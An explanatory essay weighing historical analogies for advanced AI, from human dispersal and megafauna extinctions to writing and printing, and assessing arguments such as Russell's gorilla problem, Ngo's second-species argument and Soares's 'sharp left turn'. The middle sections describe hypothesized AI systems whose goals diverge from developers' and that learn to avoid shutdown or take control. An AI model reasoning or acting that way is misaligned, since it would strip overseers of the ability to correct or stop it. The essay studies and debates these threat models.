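# Historical analogies for advanced AI, from the first human migrations to ocean exploration

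## What does it mean to compare AI with past expansions of human capability?

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Because it includes systems that nobody has built yet, people often explain it by comparing it with earlier expansions of what humans could do, such as the spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa, farming, writing, ocean voyaging, printing and the Industrial Revolution.

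These comparisons lead to very different conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws reassurance from history that technology makes lives better. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* is gloomier. It looks further back, to Darwinian competition, in which most organisms live close to the edge of survival, and warns that AI could disrupt the comfort that many people now enjoy. *Pay more attention to Artificial Intelligence* (Douthat, 2026), a newspaper column, likens the present to the early 1500s, when Europeans had reached the Americas but did not yet grasp what that meant.

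Schlott and the Scientific American article can hardly both be right about where AI leads, though both draw on real history. Their historical examples can't settle the disagreement without an argument for why they are relevant to AI.

### The source cases

A source case is the past event or technology that someone reasons from, and the target is what they want to explain or predict, which here is AI. Six source cases come up repeatedly.

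| Source case | Rough date | What people gained | What AI could correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersal (the spread of *Homo sapiens* within and out of Africa) | Tens of thousands of years ago, over many millennia | A presence on almost every continent | The newly capable species, or the tools and knowledge it carried |
| Farming | About 12,000 to 8000 BCE | Food from domesticated plants and animals; settled communities | A new basis for production |
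| Writing | More than 5,000 years ago | Records that outlast memory | A store and carrier of knowledge |
| Ocean voyaging | European crossings to the Americas from 1492; other peoples' voyages much earlier | Lasting contact between continents | The unknown ocean, or a distant crew acting for a sponsor |
| Printing | Europe from about 1450; China and Korea centuries earlier | Cheap copies of texts | The press |
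| Industrialisation | Britain, mid-18th to mid-19th century | Mechanised production and sustained economic growth | The steam engine, or the whole transformation |

The dates are round numbers. Those for farming come from Urban's popular essay *History Lessons for the AI Revolution*, which gives them only as rough estimates.

The implications of a comparison depend heavily on the last column. If AI corresponds to the press, people still operate it, but if it corresponds to *Homo sapiens* arriving on a new continent, people today are in the position of whoever lived there before. Two writers can therefore use the same source case and disagree completely because they have matched AI with different things in it.

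López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024) give a different list in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, running from the control of fire through the wheel and penicillin to space exploration, and they concede that the order is debatable. They also note that other technologies once looked just as disruptive but did not succeed. Any such table, including the one above, contains only the successes, so it cannot show how often promising technologies fail.

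People also compare AI to things other than historical events. Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey he does not claim is complete. They include a trick that depends entirely on hype, a brain, a slave, a judge, an animal, a pollutant and a supernatural entity beyond human control. The agricultural and industrial revolutions appear under one of the 55 entries, "revolutionary technology".

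### How an argument by analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the basic form of the argument, roughly as follows.

1. The source S resembles the target T in certain known respects.
2. S has some further feature Q.
3. So, plausibly, T has Q as well, or something like Q.

Thomas Reid argued by analogy in 1785. The other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the earth does, and some have moons. Since the earth supports life, Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that the other planets do too.

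In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as the earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations run down a single column and concern whether one feature is connected to another, such as whether having a moon helps a planet support life. Reid's argument looks so weak now because he had many horizontal similarities but knew very little about the vertical relations.

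Hesse's scheme comes with three labels, which the encyclopedia entry traces to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy covers features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The conclusion is always about one of these neutral features, since the others are already known and don't need to be inferred.

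Counting similarities and subtracting differences doesn't work as a way to judge an analogy. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do. An extra similarity can even weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, so it resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold makes life less likely.

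Hesse therefore required that the similarities be causally connected to the inferred feature in the source. She also required that no known difference remove anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. On her view, the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

Bartha thinks this is on the right track but a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. His argument was good even though he knew only that the twelve properties went together with the thirteenth, not what caused the link. Bartha's own account has two tests. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the source between the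 known similarities and the further feature. The second, potential for generalization, requires reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical disanalogy to prevent it. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion.

Arguments from history to AI nearly always rest on a causal connection. The argument has to establish what caused the past outcome, and whether that cause, or something that plays the same role, is present in AI. The two cases need not look alike. *Analogy*, by the psychologist Gentner (2025), defines analogy as the same system of relations holding among different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The fact that AI is software and a steam engine is iron matters a good deal to an argument about how fast copies can spread, but hardly matters to one about what happens to wages when a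 machine takes over a task.

Even a sound analogy may prove little. Bartha distinguishes analogical arguments that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show it is worth investigating. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically use analogy in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger methods. Advanced AI is such a field, so comparisons with the past are common but deserve only modest confidence.

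### A worked example: printing and conflict

In *Making sense of the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas), Iskander Rehman writes that the printing press sped up innovation but also spread disinformation and state propaganda, which helped intensify Europe's wars of religion in the 16th and 17th centuries. One could infer from this that AI will also contribute to violent conflict.

| Part of the argument | Printing in Europe | AI that writes |
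|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Texts became much cheaper to produce | Texts become much cheaper to produce |
| Negative analogy | The press copied what people had written | AI composes new text |
| Neutral analogy | Institutions had time to learn to govern print | Nobody knows whether they will have time |
| Causal link | Cheap copies carried polemic to many more readers and hardened religious divisions | Cheap text would have to reach more readers, or sway them more |
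| Inferred feature | Printing helped to fan wars | AI may help to fan conflict |

The first consideration is prior association, or whether similar wars had followed printing elsewhere. According to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), presses had appeared in some 250 to 280 European towns by 1500, so polemic could certainly spread. But the same column notes that the Chinese and Koreans had been printing for centuries before Gutenberg. If similar wars did not follow printing there, an argument that the press caused the wars in Europe has to identify which European circumstance made the difference. The cause may well be printing combined with another factor, and the analogy would then require AI to have a counterpart to that factor.

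Potential for generalization is harder to judge, because the same difference between printing and AI can weaken or strengthen the argument, depending on how printing did its damage. Copies were scarce in 1450. By the time AI could write fluently, the internet had already made copying nearly free, so AI makes composition easier instead. The argument is weaker if printing did its damage by reaching people who had never held a pamphlet, since that step has no obvious equivalent now. If the damage came from the volume of polemic, the step carries over, and the difference listed under "negative analogy" makes the worry worse, because a machine that composes can produce a different pamphlet for each reader.

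The comparison with Gutenberg's printing press is a reason to investigate AI-written propaganda, but it doesn't justify forecasting a war. Researchers can measure directly whether such text changes readers' minds, and a good measurement should count for more than the historical resemblance.

### Four uses of a historical comparison

People use these comparisons for at least four purposes: to convey how big a change is, to explain a mechanism, to predict an outcome and to recommend a policy. A comparison that works for one purpose can fail for another.

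A historical comparison requires the fewest assumptions when it is used only to convey the size of a change. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams tells Mounk that he expects a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in a much shorter time. This comparison requires only some common measure of size, not a shared cause.

Economists have a category for large technological changes. A general-purpose technology starts with much room for improvement, comes into wide use, serves many purposes and has many spillover effects, meaning effects on activities beyond the one that adopts it. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer are standard examples. Nuclear weapons are not, although they changed warfare profoundly. That gap led Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*,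 to distinguish three levels of AI by the change it could bring about:

- Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain, such as war or education, in a way that is practically irreversible. Their historical parallel is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could do the same across most important aspects of life, with a general rise in economic productivity as one sign. The parallels are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
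- Radically transformative AI could in addition shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being to an extreme degree, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible. The parallels are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

All three levels share practical irreversibility, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo the change. Getting rid of electricity now, for example, would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Calling AI "the new electricity" is therefore a different claim from calling it "the new Industrial Revolution", though people often use the two interchangeably. Neither claim implies that the change would be good or bad, since a collapse in human well-being would also count as a radical change in the measures.

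Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreement that any single technology has caused change at the top level by itself, though plant domestication and steam power may have started it. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies together with social conditions. They suggest that AI might still cause change at that level, because it is more a method that yields many technologies than a single technology.

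A comparison that explains a mechanism has to get the causal link right, but it need not predict the outcome. The science writer George Musser, whom Rehman cites, points out that the first steam pumps came from tinkering, well before there was a robust theory of thermodynamics. This example helps explain how engineers can build AI systems that work without being able to explain fully why they work, but it doesn't show whether those systems will make people better off.

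Predicting from a historical analogy requires knowing the mechanism and the surrounding conditions, and choosing an end date. Mounk asks whether people in 1800 should have worried that industrialisation would impoverish the urban poor, as it did at least in its early stages, before it helped to make the world much richer. A forecaster who judges the outcome by the slums in Dickens's novels will draw a different lesson from this case than one who judges it by living standards today. The argument that humanity will come through this change because it has come through every other since its hunter-gatherer days is also a prediction. One can test how often such forecasts come true, but how apt the comparison feels does not settle the answer.

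Using an analogy to recommend a policy demands the most, because the prediction must hold, the remedy must have worked in the source case, and it must be feasible in the new one. The Institute for Law & AI survey notes that proposals to model an AI body on the International Atomic Energy Agency or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, tend to include unstated assumptions about how AI resembles what those organisations deal with. Nuclear weapons are a fair comparison for how deeply a technology can alter war, but a weaker guide to policy. Inspectors can account for uranium because it is physical and hard to enrich, whereas anyone who holds a trained model can copy it as a file. A proposal for AI inspections therefore needs something else for inspectors to track, perhaps computer chips. Rehman adds that the nuclear field has no equivalent of the alignment problem, the difficulty of keeping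 a superintelligent system's values and actions compatible with the aims of those it is meant to serve.

Rehman recommends combining comparisons, and borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's description of AI as a messy mix of printing press, steam engine and atomic bomb. This is a good way to find questions, but it is less useful for prediction because almost anything that happens will resemble one of the three.

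### Three suspected disanalogies

Some critics think no historical case will help. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* reports the view of Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber technology policy at Oxford, that past technological revolutions are poor guides to AI and give people a false sense of security. Such objections rest mainly on three suspected differences between AI and past technologies.

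- Speed: AI may improve and spread within years, where earlier changes gave people and institutions generations to adjust.
- Control: an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal over many steps and takes actions itself, may act against its makers' intentions, whereas a plough or a printing press pursued no goals.
- Irreversibility: a change made by AI might leave nobody in a position to correct it, while people who lived through earlier changes could still repair some of the damage.

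## What does the spread of humans out of Africa suggest about a more capable intelligence?

Writers who compare AI with the spread of *Homo sapiens* usually cast AI as the newly arrived species. Two influential arguments draw on this comparison. The first is that the most intelligent species ends up deciding what happens to the others, and the second is that a creature that becomes intelligent enough stops serving the purpose that shaped it. Both depend on why humans succeeded, which archaeologists and geneticists now explain rather differently from the popular story.

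### Many departures from Africa, one that lasted

Fossils suggest that *Homo sapiens* left Africa several times, rather than once as in the popular story. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* dates early *Homo sapiens* to about 210,000 years ago in Europe, 177,000 in south-western Asia and 100,000 to 80,000 in China. But people outside Africa today get most of their ancestry from a later expansion, which began about 50,000 years ago. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, infer that the earlier migrants contributed little or nothing to that expansion. Those migrants probably left during wet periods in the Sahara and Arabia, and they failed to establish lasting populations.

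The later migrants succeeded even though the easiest route out of Africa was probably harder by then. To find out what had changed, Hallett and colleagues gathered 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa, spanning 120,000 to 14,000 years ago, and matched each one with a reconstruction of the local climate and vegetation at the time. They then compared two statistical models. In one, people tolerated the same conditions throughout, so their range could shift only when the climate did. In the other, the conditions they tolerated could change. Because many dates are uncertain and old sites are scarce, they resampled the data and repeated the comparison 100 times. The model with changing tolerance was clearly better 91 times.

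According to this analysis, people moved into a wider range of habitats from about 70,000 years ago, including the forests of West and Central Africa and eventually the edges of the Sahara. A separate set of climate simulations gave similar results. But the evidence is coarse, with only two data points for tropical rainforest in the whole dataset, and it doesn't explain why the range of habitats widened.

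Hallett and colleagues doubt the usual explanations, a new technology or a sudden gain in intelligence, because complex weapons and signs of symbolic behaviour go back well before 70,000 years ago, while the large cumulative changes in the archaeological record came after the migrants had left. Andrea Manica, a co-author, told The New York Times (2025) that African populations had become "a more connected species", among whom ideas travelled further. Max Planck Society's *Before dispersing out of Africa, humans learned to thrive in diverse habitats* suggests a feedback in which contact between groups helped them extend their ranges, and larger ranges brought more contact. *A dispersal of Homo sapiens from southern to eastern Africa* offers some genetic support. It finds signs in mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, of a migration soon after 70,000 years ago that could have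 carried cultural traits to the region from which people later left the continent. The role of contact is still a hypothesis, because the habitat models contain no measure of it.

Some of the people who left Africa reached Australia and New Guinea, which were then a single landmass because the sea was lower. Open water still separated it from Asia, so they must have had rafts or boats of some kind. Archaeologists dispute when they arrived. Many estimates are near 50,000 years ago, and some are much earlier. The migrants also met and had children with other kinds of human, including Neanderthals and Denisovans, a group scientists first identified from its genes. Both groups disappeared as separate populations, but most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA, and people in New Guinea and Australia also carry Denisovan DNA.

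### What happened to other large animals

Large animals did much worse, and living ones carry evidence of this in their genomes. An animal inherits one copy of its genome from each parent. The more the two copies differ at a given stretch, the longer ago their common ancestor lived. Recent common ancestors are more frequent in small populations, so geneticists can estimate from a single animal's genome how large its species' breeding population was at various times in the past.

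Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, applied this method to 139 living species of large land animals and found declines in 91% of them. In their fitted global trend, populations fell by about 3% between one million and 50,000 years ago, then by about another 89% up to the present. They also estimate that the total number of large wild animals, including species now extinct, has dropped from about 1.1 billion to 80 million. The starting figure is very uncertain, because another calculation gave about 95 billion.

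Climate is the obvious alternative explanation, because ice ages came and went over the same period. Bergman and colleagues tested it by estimating how each species' numbers followed temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then using that relationship to predict its numbers over the most recent 100,000 years. The predictions were good at first but became steadily worse towards the present. The last warm period before ours, more than 116,000 years ago, had a similar climate but many more large animals. Of the 32 models they compared, the best left out climate and had each species decline at an accelerating rate after people arrived in its region.

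This makes it hard to argue that climate alone was responsible for the decline, but it is weaker evidence that humans alone were. The method averages over thousands of years, so it could miss the effects of a short cold spell. In the Americas, the decline began before the known date of human arrival. A model in which something changes when humans arrive will also fit any decline that started at about that time, whatever caused it.

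Comparing continents is a better test, because people reached them at very different times. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review of the evidence, reports that losses were most severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, and milder in Africa and southern Asia, where large animals had lived alongside humans for far longer. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) had found a similar pattern by mapping extinct large mammals country by country, and climate change doesn't easily explain it.

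Researchers still disagree about what caused the megafauna extinctions in North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated population sizes from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds in each period, and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, object that such counts mix real population changes with uncertainty in the dates. Their own analysis favours climate as the explanation.

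There is much less doubt that humans wiped out the moa, the large flightless birds of New Zealand. *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014), by Holdaway and colleagues, calls them the only large animals of the period whose extinction humans clearly caused. Archaeology's *The Arrival of People Doomed New Zealand’s Moa* (2014) reports radiocarbon dates showing that people on the South Island began to hunt moa after about 1314, and that the last ones had probably died by 1425. Holdaway and colleagues estimate that while moa survived in the habitable parts of the eastern South Island, New Zealand never had more than 2,000 Polynesians, or about one person per 100 square kilometres.

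So few people could wipe out the moa because the birds bred slowly and, as Science News' *Few humans were needed to wipe out New Zealand’s moa* explains, had no experience of such an efficient predator. The settlers also destroyed habitat. Across the eastern Pacific, *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* finds a wave of bird extinctions that peaked around 1300 at roughly 80 times the normal rate, and attributes it to the arrival of people with their pigs, dogs, chickens and rats. People could cause these extinctions without intending to.

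### The second-species argument

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the AI version of this worry the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people do. Russell asks whether humans could end up in the same position relative to machines more intelligent than themselves.

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) calls this the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. His argument is roughly as follows.

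1. People will build AI systems that are much better than humans at the general cognitive skills with which humans understand the world.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour.
3. Their goals will by default conflict with what people want, because human desires are complicated and the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
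4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.

The history of other species supports only part of this argument. It gives some reason to think that a large enough advantage in ability leads to control, which is the move from step 1 to step 4. It is not evidence about whether AI systems will have goals of their own, or whether those goals will be bad for people. People design AI systems, train them and test them before release, which gorillas never did with humans, so steps 2 and 3 need evidence about AI itself.

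Greater ability does not necessarily bring control. AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about the future of AI, points out that a calculator is better at sums than any human but does not control anyone. It also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument as an intuition pump but calls it "very far from airtight logic". He is right about both, because the extinction of the moa shows that a small group with a large advantage can wipe out another species without meaning to, but not what sort of advantage an AI system would need.

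### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares uses human evolution to make a different argument, about humans and the process that produced them. He starts from inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how successfully an animal passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and through its relatives. Natural selection favoured apes with high fitness, but apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, not because they had reasoned about fitness. In their surroundings, these urges usually led to offspring.

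Humans developed a general ability to understand and reshape the world. This ability extended far beyond anything natural selection had rewarded, and humans landed on the moon without generations of selective breeding for rocket engineering. Their urges did not change to match, and people who understand inclusive genetic fitness still use condoms and enjoy food for its own sake.

Soares expects something similar to happen with AI. Developers train a system to behave well in situations they can set up, much as natural selection shaped behaviour in ancestral surroundings. He expects that at some point a system will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's abilities will carry over to the new situations but its good behaviour will not.

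He thinks the difference arises because accurate thinking is useful for almost any task, and many kinds of training therefore teach the same lessons about it. Nothing similar pulls a system's goals towards its developers' goals, because a system can reason well while pursuing almost any goal. Greater ability can even undermine earlier training. A system trained to let its operators switch it off may work out that it can achieve little once it is off, and start avoiding shutdown.

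This argument makes one claim about speed, that ability will rise abruptly, and one about goals, that good behaviour in training won't survive the rise. The claims need separate evidence, because a system could end up with the wrong goals after a slow rise or keep its goals through an abrupt one.

To support the claim about speed, Soares notes that humans with machines far outperform other animals in airspeed, altitude and carrying capacity. But *Homo sapiens* is hundreds of thousands of years old, and people have flown in powered aircraft for little more than a century, so the aeroplane did not come from a recent improvement in the brain. Soares mentions the objection that humans owe their power to culture, but he chooses not to argue the point in that essay.

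### Brains or cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that each generation learns from the last and adds to. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made the best-known case that cumulative culture, rather than individual intelligence, explains human success. He points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent than the locals, but they didn't know which plants to eat or how to prepare them, which the locals had learned over generations of trial and error. Henrich argues that large, well-connected populations build up more of this knowledge, while small, isolated ones can lose it, as he thinks happened in Tasmania.

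The dispersal evidence fits his account fairly well. *Homo sapiens* reached Europe some 160,000 years before their lasting expansion began. If a human brain were enough for dominance, those earlier migrants should have done better. Brains may have kept changing in ways that fossil skulls don't record, but a late leap in intelligence is hard to reconcile with the early signs of symbolic behaviour, or with a range of habitats that widened over some 20,000 years.

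Brains still matter. Other apes learn from one another without building up anything like human technology, so some feature of human brains presumably made that accumulation possible. But Henrich disputes that individual reasoning was the main cause of the human rise. If he is right, the rise was collective, and it was slow relative to a human lifetime, though very fast by evolutionary standards.

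### Is evolution evidence about AI at all?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses cumulative culture to reject Soares's argument entirely. He begins by arguing that evolution uses learning inefficiently, because nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation.

He roughly estimates how much faster knowledge accumulates through culture than through genes. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one step. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster. The inputs are guesses, and a brain update isn't equivalent to a generation of selection, but even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still be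 about 100 times faster.

Once humans could pass on what they learned, a sharp rise was almost inevitable. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable gain to make from preserving learning that would otherwise be lost. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of small systems for a lifetime each and then deleting them. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computation than its predecessor, so recovering the earlier work would add relatively little.

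Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. In Bartha's terms, he is claiming a critical disanalogy.

Pope also rejects the claim about goals. Modern people learn from birth in modern surroundings, not on the savanna, so he regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs of the same design. Differences in their behavior therefore aren't an example of one trained system going wrong in a new place.

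In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz objects that we would have almost no precedents left if we discarded every one whose exact mechanism is absent from AI. Pope replies, in the discussion of Mowshowitz's *Response*, that two situations can look alike but have such different causal structures that one provides no evidence about the other. That is correct in principle, but it leaves open how to describe the mechanism in the human case. AI lacks the mechanism if it was natural selection throwing away a billion steps of learning in every generation, but AI might share it if it was a new way of accumulating knowledge overtaking the process that created it.

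Other critics doubt that anyone understands the human case well enough for Pope's argument to work. Many animals teach or imitate, so the ability to pass on learning can't have been entirely missing before humans. Perhaps the decisive step was an innovation, such as symbolic language, that made existing ways of passing on learning far more useful, in which case a small change could have had very large effects. Culture also produced abrupt changes long after human brains had reached roughly their present form. Hallett and colleagues describe an African record of long periods of stasis broken by brief bursts of innovation, and farming later transformed human societies.

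Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has described only part of how knowledge grows. People have to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. AI language models clearly do the first. Byrnes judged in January 2025 that publicly available models did little of the other two, because a model could detect a mistake during a conversation without being permanently corrected. He expected later systems to do all three. If he is right, AI could have its own version of the human transition, though he thinks it would probably take longer than a single training run.

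Pope also allows that AI could rise quickly, if AI systems speed up AI research or seek out new data that give them new abilities. But he expects either process to be less abrupt than the human rise and easier to study in advance, because developers can experiment on existing systems.

### What survives if culture did the work

The second-species argument still holds, but in a changed form. Moa hunters owed their advantage to skills passed down to them rather than to exceptional brains, but this did not improve the moa's chances. If pooled knowledge is what gave humans control, though, the intelligence of a single AI system is a poor measure of the danger. The number of systems, how freely they share what they learn, and whether they can build on it would matter more.

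The slow pace of the human rise also offers limited reassurance about AI. People spent tens of thousands of years building up knowledge that they later wrote down, and an AI system can learn from much of that writing during training. However, people can also learn from AI systems, whereas gorillas could not learn from human writing. People can use an AI system's discoveries, provided that they can still understand and check them.

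Evolution offers little support for the claim about speed. The human record is not a good example of one mind suddenly becoming far more capable, and it gives no timetable for AI. But it suggests that progress can accelerate without any change in the brain, when individuals find a better way to share and accumulate knowledge. An AI developer who looks for abrupt change only when a larger model comes out could therefore miss it.

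The claim about goals depends much less on the dispute over brains and culture. Condoms came from accumulated knowledge, not from natural selection or a lone genius, and that knowledge gave people options their ancestors never had. Byrnes makes this point with a fictional designer called Ev, who creates humans 100,000 years ago, gives them drives that lead to many offspring in Pleistocene Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but she could hardly have predicted what they would do with those drives.

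Whether Ev should be disappointed is less clear. Byrnes reports that the researchers Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell argue that humans have not abandoned genetic fitness, since they still have children and have not gone extinct. Her surprise is therefore better evidence that behaviour will be hard to predict than that it will be disastrous. Ev also never checked on her creation, whereas developers can inspect and retrain an AI system. The human case is a better guide to AI systems that work unsupervised for long periods and invent new options than to systems whose work people review at every step.

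## Is AI like writing and printing?

If humans owe their power mainly to knowledge that they share and build on, the closest precedents for AI may be the tools for storing and spreading that knowledge. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI with writing on roughly these grounds. AI lets people delegate some of their reasoning to a machine, much as writing let them record things on clay or paper instead of remembering them. But the effects of writing and printing came more slowly, and depended more on other factors, than such comparisons usually suggest.

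### How writing began

The oldest known writing dates from the late fourth millennium BCE in southern Mesopotamia, now part of Iraq, and it began as bookkeeping. People in the region had long used small clay tokens, probably to count goods such as grain and sheep. According to the archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat, officials began to seal tokens inside hollow clay balls to record transactions. Later, they pressed the tokens into the wet surface before sealing them inside, so that anyone could check the contents without breaking the ball. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, so officials began marking flat tablets instead. Other archaeologists doubt that particular written signs descend from particular tokens, but few dispute that most of the first tablets were accounts.

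These tablets record rations, deliveries and stocks for large institutions such as temples. Most of the other tablets are word lists that trainee scribes copied. Scribes could not write down a speech with this system until they gradually began using signs to represent sounds. In Sumerian the word for "arrow" sounded like the word for "life", so a scribe could draw an arrow to write "life", which is hard to draw. Literary texts appeared several centuries after the first accounts.

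People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. The Egyptians may have done so too, or they may have got the idea from Mesopotamia. Nearly every other script comes from people who already knew about writing. The oldest Chinese texts to survive in quantity are records of divination, so writing may not always start with bookkeeping. With only three or four independent cases, it is hard to separate the effects of writing from those of the states and temples that used it.

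Writing also spread slowly. Early scripts had hundreds of signs that took years to learn, and for millennia most readers were scribes, officials, priests or merchants. Alphabets were easier to learn, but most of the world's adults could not read until the 20th century, about 5,000 years after the first tablets. People in early Greece even lost writing for several centuries.

Writing's effect on memory was much quicker, at least for institutions that had scribes. An official could look up a debt that both parties had forgotten, or compare this year's harvest with one from before he was born. Knowledge no longer had to be remembered to survive, and this is usually what people mean when they compare AI with writing.

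### The complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus*

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from around 370 BCE, Socrates makes a more specific complaint about writing than the version often cited as proof that people have always worried about new technology and have always been wrong. Fang and colleagues, for example, recount that he warned writing might "annihilate our memory", and answer that literacy vastly amplified the human intellect.

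Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus, promising that they will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the best judge of whether it will help or harm its users. He says that people who rely on writing will stop practising their memory, because they will recall things from external marks instead of from within. He calls Theuth's discovery a drug for reminding, not for remembering. He also warns that students will read a great deal without being properly taught, and will seem to know much while mostly knowing nothing.

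Socrates then adds a complaint of his own. He says written words are like the figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text always signifies the same thing. It reaches people who have no use for it as well as those who understand it, and when someone attacks it unfairly, it needs its "father", the author, to defend it. Socrates prefers live conversation, in which a teacher can suit what he says to the student. He still allows that a person may write for amusement and to store up reminders for old age.

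Thamus was talking about what individual readers would be able to do unaided, so the achievements of literate societies don't refute him. Those societies achieved what they did by pooling what their members wrote. Readers could have worse memories than their ancestors and still live in a society with far more knowledge.

Socrates' own complaint applies much less to AI. A chatbot can answer questions about what it has produced, rephrase it for a beginner and respond to an objection. Thamus's point about false confidence may apply better to AI than it did to books, because a student can get a finished answer to almost any exercise without reading anything.

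### Does literacy change how people think?

The best-known argument that literacy changes thought is *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), by the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary historian Ian Watt. It begins with how people without writing remember the past. When British officials first recorded the founding story of Gonja, a kingdom in northern Ghana, the founder in the story had seven sons, one for each division of the kingdom. Two of the divisions then disappeared. Sixty years after the first recording, the story had only five sons, and nobody seemed to have noticed the change.

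A written record would have kept all seven. Goody and Watt argued that readers can therefore find contradictions between old accounts and new ones, which makes them more sceptical and encourages them to separate history from myth. They also thought that writing helped people examine arguments step by step, and so helped produce formal logic. In their view, this happened in ancient Greece because the alphabet was easy enough for fairly many citizens to learn.

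Testing this is difficult because people who can read have usually been to school. If they do better than non-readers at logic puzzles, the reason may be literacy, but it may just as well be years of answering teachers' odd questions. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of Liberia because people there could learn to read without going to school.

The Vai invented their own script in the early 19th century, with about 200 signs for syllables. People usually learned it from a friend or relative and used it mainly for letters and personal or business records. Others learned to read Arabic in Qur'anic schools, largely by memorising the text, or English in Western-style schools. Many people could not read. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled readers of Vai with unschooled people who could not read, and with people who had learned to read Arabic or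 English at school. They gave these groups tasks that psychologists commonly used to measure abstract thinking, such as sorting objects into categories, remembering lists and solving verbal logic problems.

In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), they reported that knowing the Vai script brought no general improvement on such tasks. Western-style schooling did help with several of them, and it helped most reliably when people had to explain their answers. Each kind of literacy did come with narrower advantages, which matched what people did with it:

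- Readers of the Vai script were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it. Letter writers have similar practice, since their readers can't interrupt to ask what they mean.
- They were also better at piecing together a sentence from separately spoken syllables. The Vai script has no spaces between words, so its readers do something like this all the time.
- People who had studied the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew by one item at a time, which is close to how they had learned its verses. They had no such advantage when they could recall the items in any order.

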